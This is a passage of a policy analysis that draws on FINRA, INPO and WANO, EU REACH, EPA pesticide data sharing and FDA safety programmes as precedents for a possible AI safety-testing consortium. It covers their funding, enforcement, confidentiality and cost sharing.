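FINRA expects to spend $1.22 billion on operations in 2026 and to take in $1.62 billion. About two thirds of its revenue comes from fees based on firms' income, trading volume and number of registered staff. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams.

FINRA does not use fines to pay for daily operations or salaries. It budgets as if it will collect none, and it can spend the money only on a limited list of purposes, with approval from its board or the board's finance committee. This reduces the temptation to fine firms to raise income, although critics still object that FINRA spends the fines itself. An AI association could avoid this objection by paying its fines to the Treasury.

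FINRA's staff fell from about 4,200 to about 3,700 during 2025, mainly through a voluntary buyout, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA also approved $150 million in rebates to its members that year. It describes the cuts as an efficiency gain and the rebates as a return of unexpectedly high fees. Both explanations may be right, but the board that decides how much to spend on supervision includes people from the firms that fund it. The SEC examines FINRA's budget and pay, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checks the SEC's oversight.

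In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235. It also expelled one firm, suspended four and ordered firms to repay customers $17.1 million. Some of its work resembles pooled testing, since it watches for manipulation across 35 stock and options exchanges, and no single broker or exchange could see the whole pattern from its own records. It processes about 885 billion market events on an average day.

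### The Nasdaq affair

Until 2000 the NASD wholly owned Nasdaq, the electronic market where many of its members made their money as market makers. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and keeps the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s market makers quoted prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Similar shares on the New York and American exchanges traded at every eighth. If every dealer uses only even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay at least $250 in spread, compared with at least $125 if dealers used every eighth. Christie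 and Schultz could not rule out that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began quoting odd eighths. In a second paper, with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Defenders of the dealers said that traders in many markets round prices for convenience, but convenience does not explain why so many dealers changed a habit at the same moment. Fear of lawsuits might explain it, but that fear is at least as consistent with collusion as with innocent rounding.

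The SEC reported in August 1996, after its own investigation, that dealers had followed a pricing convention and harassed competitors who offered investors better prices. The NASD had known about the convention for years without acting effectively against it. It had also let market makers report trades late and back out of their quotes, while pursuing a group of fast traders whose tactics cost the market makers money. The association had thus used its powers against the competitors of its most influential members. An AI consortium could do the same by testing open-weight newcomers strictly and its founders leniently.

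The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It promised to give at least half the seats on its boards to people from outside the industry and to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary in 1996, and it sold its interest in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. The proceeds still make up much of FINRA's $2.3 billion reserve. The SEC also made dealers display customers' orders that offered a better price than the dealers' own. Market makers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

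Two academics, rather than the NASD or the SEC, exposed the practice. They found it because they could buy the price records and compare two markets. Researchers could similarly check whether an AI consortium graded some members more gently than others if the consortium released enough of its results, with dangerous details removed.

### Brokers who offend again

The other large test of FINRA's record, also by academics, is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019). It covers about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015, using BrokerCheck, the public database in which FINRA publishes brokers' employment and disciplinary histories.

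About 7% of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year, so roughly 72% of offenders stayed in the business. The firms that hired the dismissed advisers tended to employ other offenders too.

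These figures are an imperfect measure of FINRA's performance. Egan, Matvos and Seru counted customer complaints that ended in a settlement, and a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid legal costs. No one knows, either, how much misconduct there would have been under direct government regulation. But the concentration of repeat offenders in certain firms is harder to excuse, because FINRA had the records that showed this pattern and could have acted on it.

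In its defence, FINRA argues that the database itself protects investors. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, its economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin (2015) found that the fifth of brokers with the most worrying public records accounted for more than half of the harm to investors. That supports publishing the records, but it also strengthens the case for acting on them sooner. FINRA later responded with Rule 4111. Since 2021, firms have also had to consult FINRA before taking on certain people with recent criminal cases or several serious findings against them.

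Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and judged that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its known weaknesses. The SEC has a stake in this judgment, since it would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA closed.

### How an AI association would differ

FINRA can expel a firm without disturbing the market because thousands of others can serve its customers. If an association of a dozen AI developers expelled one, it might cut off a large share of the industry's customers, possibly including government departments, so members might doubt that it would ever expel anyone. Smaller penalties, such as delaying one model's release, would be more believable.

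An AI testing association would also depend more on each member's fees. FINRA's operating budget is about $380,000 per member firm. An association with the same total budget but only 12 members would need about $100 million from each, and one member that withheld its fees could force it to dismiss testers. The law would need to let the association collect unpaid fees through the courts.

As Thomas argues, a dozen members are easier to watch than thousands, among whom a fraudster such as Bernard Madoff can hide. But a smaller membership would not have helped in the Nasdaq affair. The evidence was in the published quotes, and the NASD failed to act because its dealers had too much influence over it.

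Brokers' duties are also more settled than AI tests. Everyone in Saad's case understood what a false expense claim was, and they argued about the penalty. FINRA ran more than 322,000 qualification exams in 2025, and examiners know the right answers. When a model fails a test for deception, its developer can plausibly argue that the test measured something else. An AI association would need an appeals panel that could judge the quality of the test as well as the developer's conduct.

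The SEC was four years old when Congress passed the Maloney Act, so a supervising agency does not need decades of experience. But the SEC already had the power to put brokers out of business, while CAISI, the closest American equivalent for AI, does not license developers. If Congress set up the association first and the agency later, the agency's staff would have to learn the field from the body they were meant to supervise. They would be better prepared if they had run their own tests before the association submitted its first rules for approval.

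## INPO and WANO: pooled safety reviews among nuclear operators

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, although the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. A presidential commission investigated, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

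INPO is a private non-profit that writes standards for running nuclear plants, sends teams to review the plants and warns every operator about faults found at one of them. No law requires operators to join, but every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member, according to INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

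In January 2025, INPO had 22 members and an operating budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. A dozen AI developers could fund a body with the same budget for about $9 million each, compared with $100 million each for one with FINRA's budget. Computing costs would probably push the AI body's budget above INPO's.

### How membership became hard to avoid

After Three Mile Island, operators feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees considers their subsequent self-regulation surprisingly successful. AI developers share this risk only in part. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them, but a smaller failure might just send that company's customers to a rival. In 1979 most electricity customers could not switch suppliers, so utilities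 lost little by helping each other.

Insurance gives operators a more immediate reason to belong to INPO. Federal rules generally require them to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover per site to stabilise and clean up a plant after an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company founded in 1980, insures every American nuclear plant. The plant owners are its members, so each helps pay for the others' accidents. The owners have told INPO to give NEIL its evaluation reports, and NEIL checks them for problems that could affect whether it insures a plant. The results also affect premiums, although INPO does not say by how much.

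An owner that left INPO would still need insurance and would have to satisfy NEIL in some other way. The mutual insurer proposed for AI developers, mentioned in the opening section, could put the same pressure on them if the law required them to buy insurance.

The NRC also relies on INPO. It requires training programmes for plant staff, and it accepts accreditation by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which works through INPO. The board has 16 to 24 members, some of them nominated by the NRC. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, explains in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that five members decide each case and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC reviews the process every year.

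The accrediting board is the closest INPO comes to public representation. INPO's directors are its chief executive and the heads of member companies. In 2007 the board of directors had 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from the utilities, according to the NRC's earlier *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. A separate council of 10 to 15 educators, scientists and other outsiders can advise the directors but cannot outvote them.

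Chief executives also put pressure on each other. In INPO's early decades, its president showed them every company's ratings by name at an annual meeting. A poor score embarrassed an executive in front of people whose own companies would suffer if his plant had an accident.

These pressures work less well on companies that have not yet built a reactor. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine firms in the Energy Department's pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Some developers also want to protect their designs, so INPO is signing confidentiality agreements with them before talks begin.

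The NRC is meanwhile planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, partly justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the newcomers stay out of INPO, they could get less scrutiny from both bodies. Congress could prevent this by making membership a condition of a reactor licence. New AI developers could likewise stay out of a voluntary consortium.

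### One evaluation, from data to premium

An evaluation begins well before anyone visits the plant. Operators send INPO data every month on output, equipment failures and other events. An INPO employee follows about six plants, looks for early signs of decline and compares notes with colleagues twice a quarter.

A team visits each plant about every two years, alternating between full peer reviews with 18 to 25 people and smaller visits. A small team starts with three people from INPO and one from another operator, and INPO adds more if the plant has been performing badly. Other operators supply much of the labour. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of their employees for short assignments in 2025, and staff on longer loans made up about a third of its technical workforce.

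The reviewers watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They also observe maintenance and other work, and compare what they see with written standards that go beyond the NRC's legal requirements. If they notice that mechanics return a pump to service without a second person checking it, a supervisor on loan from another company may know how her own plant prevents this. The team records the weakness and its likely cause, and the plant has to correct it.

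At the end, the team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. An INPO representative presents the results to the utility's chief executive and may pass on the team's hunches about problems that do not yet show up in the data. The utility receives a confidential report, which NEIL can see when assessing the risk. INPO later checks that the plant has fixed the faults.

Plants that perform better then get less attention. Just under 70% of plants were in INPO's lightest category of monitoring when Gallier interviewed Place, and INPO wants 90% in that category by 2030. The target gives plants something to work towards, but it could also tempt INPO to grade them generously.

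INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant. If a company refuses to act, INPO's chief executive first contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules, it tells the company to report the breach and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company does not.

Borrowing rivals' staff for safety reviews would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. INPO forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but an engineer who has seen a rival's unreleased model would still remember it after returning to their own company. AI testers would need stronger protection for trade secrets and model weights.

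### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, and said the problems were longstanding. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records this in its *Peach Bottom Chronology*. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

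Philadelphia Electric drew up a recovery plan, but INPO thought it did too little about failures at the top of the company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, took this criticism to the company's board in January 1988. Within months, the company's president and its chairman had both left. The plant began to restart in 1989.

INPO reached the people who could replace the company's leaders, which an inspector concerned with breaches of plant rules might not have done. But INPO had known about the decline for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, and it put this pressure on the board only after the shutdown, when the company was already losing money. The warning from fellow operators had much more effect once it was backed by a government order.

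An AI consortium could issue such warnings on a fixed timetable. For example, it could tell a developer's board about a serious unresolved fault after 30 days and the supervising agency after 60. The consortium's staff would then not have to choose between keeping a good relationship with the developer and reporting the fault.

### What happened to safety

American reactors run far more reliably than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns, called scrams, each year. By about 2010 the average was 0.36 a year. Scrams rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980. INPO reports a median above 93% at the end of 2024, although its measure excludes losses beyond a plant's control. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial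 accidents are close to record lows.

These figures measure everyday reliability better than meltdown risk, which is hard to estimate because meltdowns are so rare. Suppose a meltdown happened on average once every 10,000 years of reactor operation. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have a 64% chance of going 45 years without one. If INPO halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 80%. A clean record is likely in both cases, so it can't show whether INPO reduced the risk. An AI consortium set up to prevent a rare catastrophe would have the same difficulty showing that it works.

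INPO's effect is easier to see in particular kinds of equipment. Between 1999 and 2003, serious failures of main generators doubled, and the scrams they caused across the industry rose from two a year to about five. With roughly 100 reactors in the country, most companies would have seen one such scram at most and missed the trend. INPO started special reviews in 2004 and suspended them after performance improved. With so few failures, some of the improvement could have been luck, but the episode is still a good argument for pooling incident reports.

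The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and the industry's economics changed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and mergers to a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance, mainly through shorter outages. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety did not deteriorate at plants that regulated utilities had sold to independent power companies.

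Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way Hausman compared plants that had changed hands with plants that had not. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model instead and found, according to Camacho, that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports Rees's favourable view, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how operators would have behaved without INPO.

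Operators may also save money. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. At that cost, preventing 11 scrams a year would cover INPO's operating budget. AI developers are less likely to recover the cost of safety testing in this way.

Two sets of reviewers can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had rated the plant among its best performers, and INPO's regular reviews had not stopped the corrosion either. The NRC's oversight programme uses operating data that INPO collects, so plants don't have to report everything twice. However, an error in the data can mislead both bodies.

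### Who may read the reports

INPO keeps its evaluations from the public so that plant workers will speak freely. A mechanic may admit a mistake to a visiting colleague but stay silent if a newspaper or a lawyer could use the admission. INPO also tells members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. It shares lessons from accidents and equipment failures with all members, but not the details of individual plant evaluations.

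The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to many documents held by federal agencies. It can cover copies of files that INPO gives the NRC, but not INPO's own files. In 1984 the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events at nuclear plants. INPO had supplied them on the condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request, and the group sued.

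In 1992, after eight years, the NRC won *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* in the D.C. Circuit by seven votes to four. The federal appeals court held that an agency can withhold commercial information a company provides voluntarily if the company would not customarily make it public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Justice Department.

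The appeals court kept a stricter test for information that companies must provide. An agency could withhold it only if release was likely to make such information harder to obtain in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. Under that rule, a compulsory AI consortium might have had to accept more disclosure than a voluntary one.

In 2019, the Supreme Court changed the wider test for whether commercial information is confidential in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had asked for figures on individual shops' food-stamp sales. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The ruling is not limited to voluntary submissions, so an agency could probably promise secrecy for compulsory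 AI test results too. Congress could prevent that by ordering the agency to publish them.

Critics object that the people who live near a plant bear the risk but cannot see its score, while its insurer can. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also accused the NRC of giving way to the industry. Its *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999) says that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any improvements. Some of those decisions may have been right, since research can show that a suspected danger is small. But the public could not check whether INPO had dealt with the others. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that even the NRC's information about a plant's safety culture was hard for the public to get.

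INPO has a good case for keeping what individual workers tell its reviewers confidential. Its case for hiding every score is weaker, although publishing scores could lead plants to dispute each one and reviewers to soften them. A compulsory AI consortium would depend less on developers' goodwill because developers would have to submit their models. It could publish whether each model passed and which dangers it was tested for, while withholding employees' statements and any details that would help an attacker.

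### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators in the Soviet Union and the West extended peer review across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989. It now has about 130 members and covers almost every commercial nuclear plant in the world. Its head office is in London, and it works through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with another planned in Shanghai.

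INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which also serves plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. WANO's full reviews work much like INPO's, and the two now use common written standards. But WANO has less influence over a company that ignores its findings, because no worldwide regulator backs it and no single insurer covers all its members. Foreign companies in the Atlanta region follow INPO's rules on poor performance voluntarily.

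In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, belonged to WANO, whose reviewers had concentrated on how people ran a plant and had done little to check whether its design could withstand such a flood. That October the members agreed to review every plant at least once every four years instead of every six. They also added emergency planning, severe accidents and stored fuel to the reviews, and decided to examine companies' head offices and inspect new reactors before start-up.

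These changes addressed gaps in WANO's reviews but gave it no power to punish members. WANO still does not publish its findings on individual plants. In 2012, Japanese operators set up a national body, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which can press them more directly than WANO's London office can.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre, and INPO sent staff to help Paris with the extra plants. WANO's regional structure let these utilities change centres and remain members.

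American export controls have been harder to work around. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, these controls have reduced the material INPO shares with WANO in recent years. An international AI testing body could face this obstacle early, since the United States has already used export controls to freeze one developer's models.

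## Chemicals and medicines: laws that make rivals share safety work

The law requires European chemical makers to share safety work, whereas American nuclear operators had no legal duty to join INPO. Since June 2008 the European Union's REACH regulation has required companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Each registration must include evidence about the chemical's properties, such as whether it is flammable or poisons fish, and companies that handle larger quantities must provide more evidence. Companies registering the same chemical must share their animal studies and divide the cost.

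REACH is the nearest precedent for a law that makes companies pool their safety testing. However, a test of one developer's AI model reveals little about another's, while a study of benzene is useful to every company that makes it. AI developers could share the design of a test and the research behind it, such as a study of how well beginners perform laboratory tasks without a model's help, but someone would still have to run the test on each model.

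### From inquiry to joint file

A company that wants to register a chemical first asks the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system, whether anyone has already registered it. ECHA gives the newcomer the names and addresses of earlier registrants and tells them about the newcomer. The companies then check whether they make the same substance, which can depend on impurities and manufacturing methods.

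Next, they choose a lead registrant, which files the shared evidence for everyone. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the legal text of REACH, the lead registrant must act with the agreement of the companies it files for. The others then submit their own shorter files. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) notes that REACH has no rule for choosing the lead registrant and that the role brings no privileges.

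The newcomer must ask for any existing study on vertebrate animals it needs and may ask for other studies. The chapter of REACH headed *Objectives and general rules* (2015) forbids companies to repeat vertebrate studies. If several companies propose the same new test, ECHA gives them 90 days to agree on who will run it for all of them. If they can't agree, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* requires ECHA to pick one. A similar rule would help with a newly discovered AI danger, when each developer might otherwise wait for a rival to pay for the first good test.

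A company can opt out of parts of the shared file, for example if it has equivalent data or if joint filing would expose a valuable trade secret. It remains part of the same registration and must still share its own studies on request. ECHA's *Cost sharing between co-registrants with different data requirements* (2017) explains that the company cannot be made to pay for data it does not need, but still pays part of the administrative costs.

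Until 2018, chemicals already on the market had a more formal arrangement. Any company that signed up early to get a later registration deadline for a chemical automatically joined that chemical's "substance information exchange forum". These forums were close to compulsory consortia, but they existed only to share information and had no public representatives. They closed on 1 June 2018, the day after the last deadline.

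Many companies also formed consortia by contract, but ECHA stresses that nobody has to join one. REACH requires companies to share data but lets them decide whether they need an organisation to do it. An AI law could do the same if it were meant only to spread good tests. If it were also meant to provide shared testers, it would need an organisation to employ and fund them.

### Splitting the bill

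Before the companies share costs, they have to decide what each study is worth. Many rate its reliability from 1 (reliable without restrictions) to 4 (too poorly documented to judge). ECHA recommends paying for a study used on its own only if it scores 1 or 2. The companies can then base its value on the original invoices or the cost of repeating it. The owner may recover its costs but not make a profit. If AI developers adopted a similar scale, a firm could not charge its rivals for a test that measured the wrong thing.

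ECHA gives a hypothetical example in which seven companies need a study worth €210,000 and one of them owns it. The other six each pay the owner €30,000, so the owner bears an equal share of the cost.

Suppose an eighth company now registers. An equal share falls to €26,250, which the newcomer pays, and each of the first seven gets €3,750 back. Every agreement must include a refund mechanism unless all the companies waive it, and a newcomer can insist on one. Without refunds, the founders could profit from each late arrival. The right to payment for a study ends 12 years after a company submits it, and others can then use the study free of charge to register.

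In another version of the example, a second company owns a weaker study of the same property, worth €140,000. It gets credit for that study and pays €12,857, while the five companies without a study pay €32,857 each. Developers that had already paid for their own AI tests would probably demand similar credit. Without it, the duty to share would put firms that had invested in safety early at a disadvantage.

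Companies pay only for evidence that the law requires at their volume. In another ECHA example, ten companies share a €1.43 million file. The table adds the cost per kilogram for a company at the bottom of each volume range, with the whole price spread over one year's output.

| Yearly volume | Companies | Price of access for each | Cost per kilogram at the lowest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 tonnes | 5 | €251,300 | €0.25 |
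| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 3 | €50,800 | €0.51 |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | 2 | €10,550 | €10.55 |

The smallest companies pay a small fraction of what the largest pay, but their cost per kilogram can be about 40 times as high. With equal shares they would pay far more, at €143,000 each. Fees for AI testing that rose with revenue would avoid some of this burden on small developers, although a small developer with a dangerous model might need tests as expensive as a large one's.

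Larger companies have sometimes tried to charge smaller ones for costs they did not create. ECHA advised that companies registering for the 2018 deadline, which covered the smallest volumes, should not have to pay for earlier meetings about tests that only high-volume makers needed.

### When companies cannot agree

Both sides must make "every effort" to agree on fair terms. The old forum rule, *Article 30 Sharing of data involving tests* (2019), gave the owner of a study one month to prove its cost. If the companies could not agree on how to divide the cost, they had to split it equally.

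Today a newcomer that cannot reach an agreement can file a claim with ECHA through an online form. According to ECHA's *Settling disputes arising from the failure to reach an agreement* (2021), ECHA asks the other company for evidence of the negotiations and compares how hard each side tried. ECHA has a month to decide, not counting the time it spends waiting for that evidence. If it finds for the newcomer, it lets the newcomer use the data once the newcomer proves, within two months, that it has paid the owner a share of the cost. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, the owner can go to a national court if it thinks the payment was too small, and can appeal against ECHA's decision.

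ECHA can thus grant access without having to set the correct price of hundreds of toxicology studies. The owner can still get paid through the courts, but it cannot keep a competitor out of the market by refusing every offer.

ECHA lists 15 decisions between February 2022 and January 2024, and 14 of them favoured the newcomer. Seven of the 15 involved delays or unanswered messages. But nine of the 14 favourable decisions never led to final permission, because the newcomer did not prove it had paid or the dispute ended otherwise. Some of these newcomers may have settled privately after ECHA backed them, while others may have given up.

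Earlier complaints to ECHA involved vague cost breakdowns, unexplained price rises and missing refund mechanisms. Newcomers also lost some cases. In December 2018, for example, ECHA rejected a claim from a company that had made little effort to contact the owner and had not treated the complaint as a last resort.

The process can be too slow for a company with a deadline. In a case that later went to appeal, a company asked ECHA for access to animal studies on 12 April 2018 and received a favourable decision on 24 July, after the last registration deadline for existing chemicals on 31 May. An AI developer that waited three months for access to a compulsory test might miss a product launch, so an AI agency would need to grant provisional access within days.

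### Trustees and representatives

Companies that share safety data can also learn each other's sales, suppliers and manufacturing methods. REACH therefore forbids them from exchanging figures on output, sales or market share. When they need such figures to calculate costs, ECHA recommends using an independent trustee, such as a law firm, a consultant or a laboratory.

The trustee signs a confidentiality agreement, collects and checks each company's figures, and returns either a combined total or an individual invoice. ECHA suggests combining figures from at least three companies. If only two companies reported a total of 900 tonnes, one that made 400 would know that its rival made 500. With three companies, it would know only what the other two made together.

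Trustees can also review a study that contains trade secrets and tell the other companies whether it is good enough to use. Alternatively, the owner can remove the confidential parts or let named people read the study in a room where they may not copy it. In AI testing, a trustee could collect results from every developer and publish the range of scores without naming anyone. This would protect the developers' secrets, but customers and regulators would not know which models had scored badly, so an agency would still need the individual results.

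A company that wants to hide its interest in a chemical can negotiate through a third-party representative. The other companies see only the representative's name, while the company itself remains legally responsible and files its own registration.

A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint a different kind of agent, an "only representative" based in the EU, who takes over its EU importers' registration duties (CNRS, 2007). Otherwise, each importer would have to register the same chemical separately. An only representative who works for several manufacturers must take care not to share one client's import figures with another. The EU AI Act has a similar role, the authorised representative, for foreign developers of general-purpose models.

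### What REACH cost and achieved

By the 2018 deadline, companies had filed about 88,000 registrations for some 21,500 chemicals. The European Commission's 2018 review estimated that registration for the first two deadlines cost between €2.3 billion and €2.6 billion. In 2003, the Commission had forecast about €2.3 billion for the whole eleven-year programme. Much of the money paid for evidence that each company would have needed even without a duty to share, so the total does not measure the cost of cooperation.

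No one has directly counted the animal tests that sharing prevented. Each chemical had about four registrations on average, so companies would have needed roughly four times as many animals if every registrant had repeated every study. That is an upper limit, because many registrants needed little data and some would have bought studies voluntarily. Costanza Rovida and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, even with sharing, REACH had used or would use about 4.2 million animals, well above an official forecast of 2.6 million.

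The shared files have been disappointing. CIRS's *ECHA Asks Registrants to Improve REACH Data Compliance*, a consultancy's summary, reports that ECHA checked 286 registrations in 2018 and asked for more information in 211 of them (74%). ECHA mainly chose chemicals it was already worried about, so the typical file was probably better. Even so, every company that relies on a joint file shares its gaps, as with the common test discussed at the start.

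REACH gives companies some protection against this. Each company is liable for the evidence that the lead registrant files for it, and ECHA advises companies to obtain the study results, not just a code that lets them join the registration. But a company with a handful of employees may not be able to judge a toxicology study. ECHA charges small firms much lower fees, but this does not reduce the price of the studies or the time needed to negotiate.

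### Paying for a rival's pesticide data

American pesticide law adopted a similar arrangement three decades earlier. Companies must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they sell it. Under amendments passed in 1978, a later applicant may rely on a rival's safety studies if it offers to pay for them. The company that first registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its studies for ten years. After that, rivals must offer to pay if they want to cite the studies, until 15 years after the company submitted them.

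If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. An applicant that refuses to take part loses its registration, and a data owner that refuses loses its right to payment. The EPA does not delay the registration during the dispute, so the owner gains nothing by dragging out the talks. Under REACH, a newcomer has to pay something before it can use the data. The American rule is better for applicants who need to move quickly, but it makes data owners wait for their money.

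The chemical company Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the studies it submitted to the EPA, and sued to stop the agency from using them to benefit its competitors. The Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, because their value lies in keeping others from using them. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted each study.

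| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy or exclusive use | No taking |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential and not use them for rivals without consent | Possibly a taking, with compensation due |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, on terms set out in advance | No taking |

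Monsanto could not block the use of its data from the middle period. It had to seek compensation through arbitration before it could sue the government for any shortfall. The Court also accepted that data sharing served the public because it avoided duplicate research and let new products reach the market sooner, even though Monsanto's competitors gained most directly.

A federal law that told AI developers in advance which test data they would have to share would therefore have a strong legal position. Data they had already given the government would be harder to share. If CAISI had promised confidentiality to a developer that volunteered its model for testing, a later law that opened the results to rivals would resemble the EPA's broken promise. Congress could avoid most of this problem by applying the sharing requirement only to new submissions.

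Later cases limit how far the government can rely on *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it made them hand over. The Court said that permission to sell dangerous pesticides is a special benefit to which the government can attach conditions, but that selling raisins is not. AI developers would argue that releasing software is an ordinary business like selling raisins. The government would reply that a model able to help design a biological weapon is more like a pesticide. Its argument would be stronger if Congress had already required a licence for such models.

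The legal risk also depends on what information a law makes companies disclose. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of individual cigarette brands. An AI developer could make a similar case against a rule that exposed its training methods or gave its weights to competitors. Either would harm the developer far more than sharing test questions. A consortium that needs only the tests and their results therefore has good reason not to require more.

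Pesticide makers also challenged the arbitration. They argued that Congress had given private arbitrators a job that belonged to judges, since courts could overturn an award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985). It reasoned that Congress had created the right to payment as part of a regulatory scheme, so it could choose a quick and simple way to settle the amount.

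That decision would support arbitration over how developers divide the cost of a test, but not clearly arbitrators' power to fine a developer or ban its model. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties. The horseracing rulings are another reason to leave punishment to public officials and judges.

### Shared programmes for risky medicines

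Rival drug makers can also share a safety programme. A 2007 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a medicine that is useful but unusually dangerous. The strictest programmes control who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Thalidomide, for example, causes severe birth defects, so its programme requires pregnancy tests and contraception for patients who could become pregnant.

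A company that wanted to sell a generic copy of a drug with such restrictions was normally required by law to run one shared programme with the maker of the original brand, which would give doctors and pharmacists one set of forms and one database. The FDA could waive the requirement if the burden outweighed the benefit, or if the generic company had failed to get a licence for a patented or secret part of the programme.

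This gave brand companies a reason to delay. Suppose a drug brings in $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, and generic competitors would take half of those sales. Each month of negotiation then saves the brand company about $42 million in sales. The company can prolong the talks with reasonable questions about costs, voting rights, confidentiality and who pays if a patient is harmed.

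In January 2012 the FDA told Reckitt Benckiser, the maker of the addiction drug Suboxone, to set up a shared safety programme with companies seeking to sell generic versions. Those companies accused Reckitt of stalling. In February 2013 the FDA waived the requirement and approved generic tablets with a separate programme. Drug buyers sued Reckitt, but a federal judge in Philadelphia ruled in 2014 that its alleged refusal to cooperate did not by itself violate antitrust law, which rarely requires a company to help its rivals.

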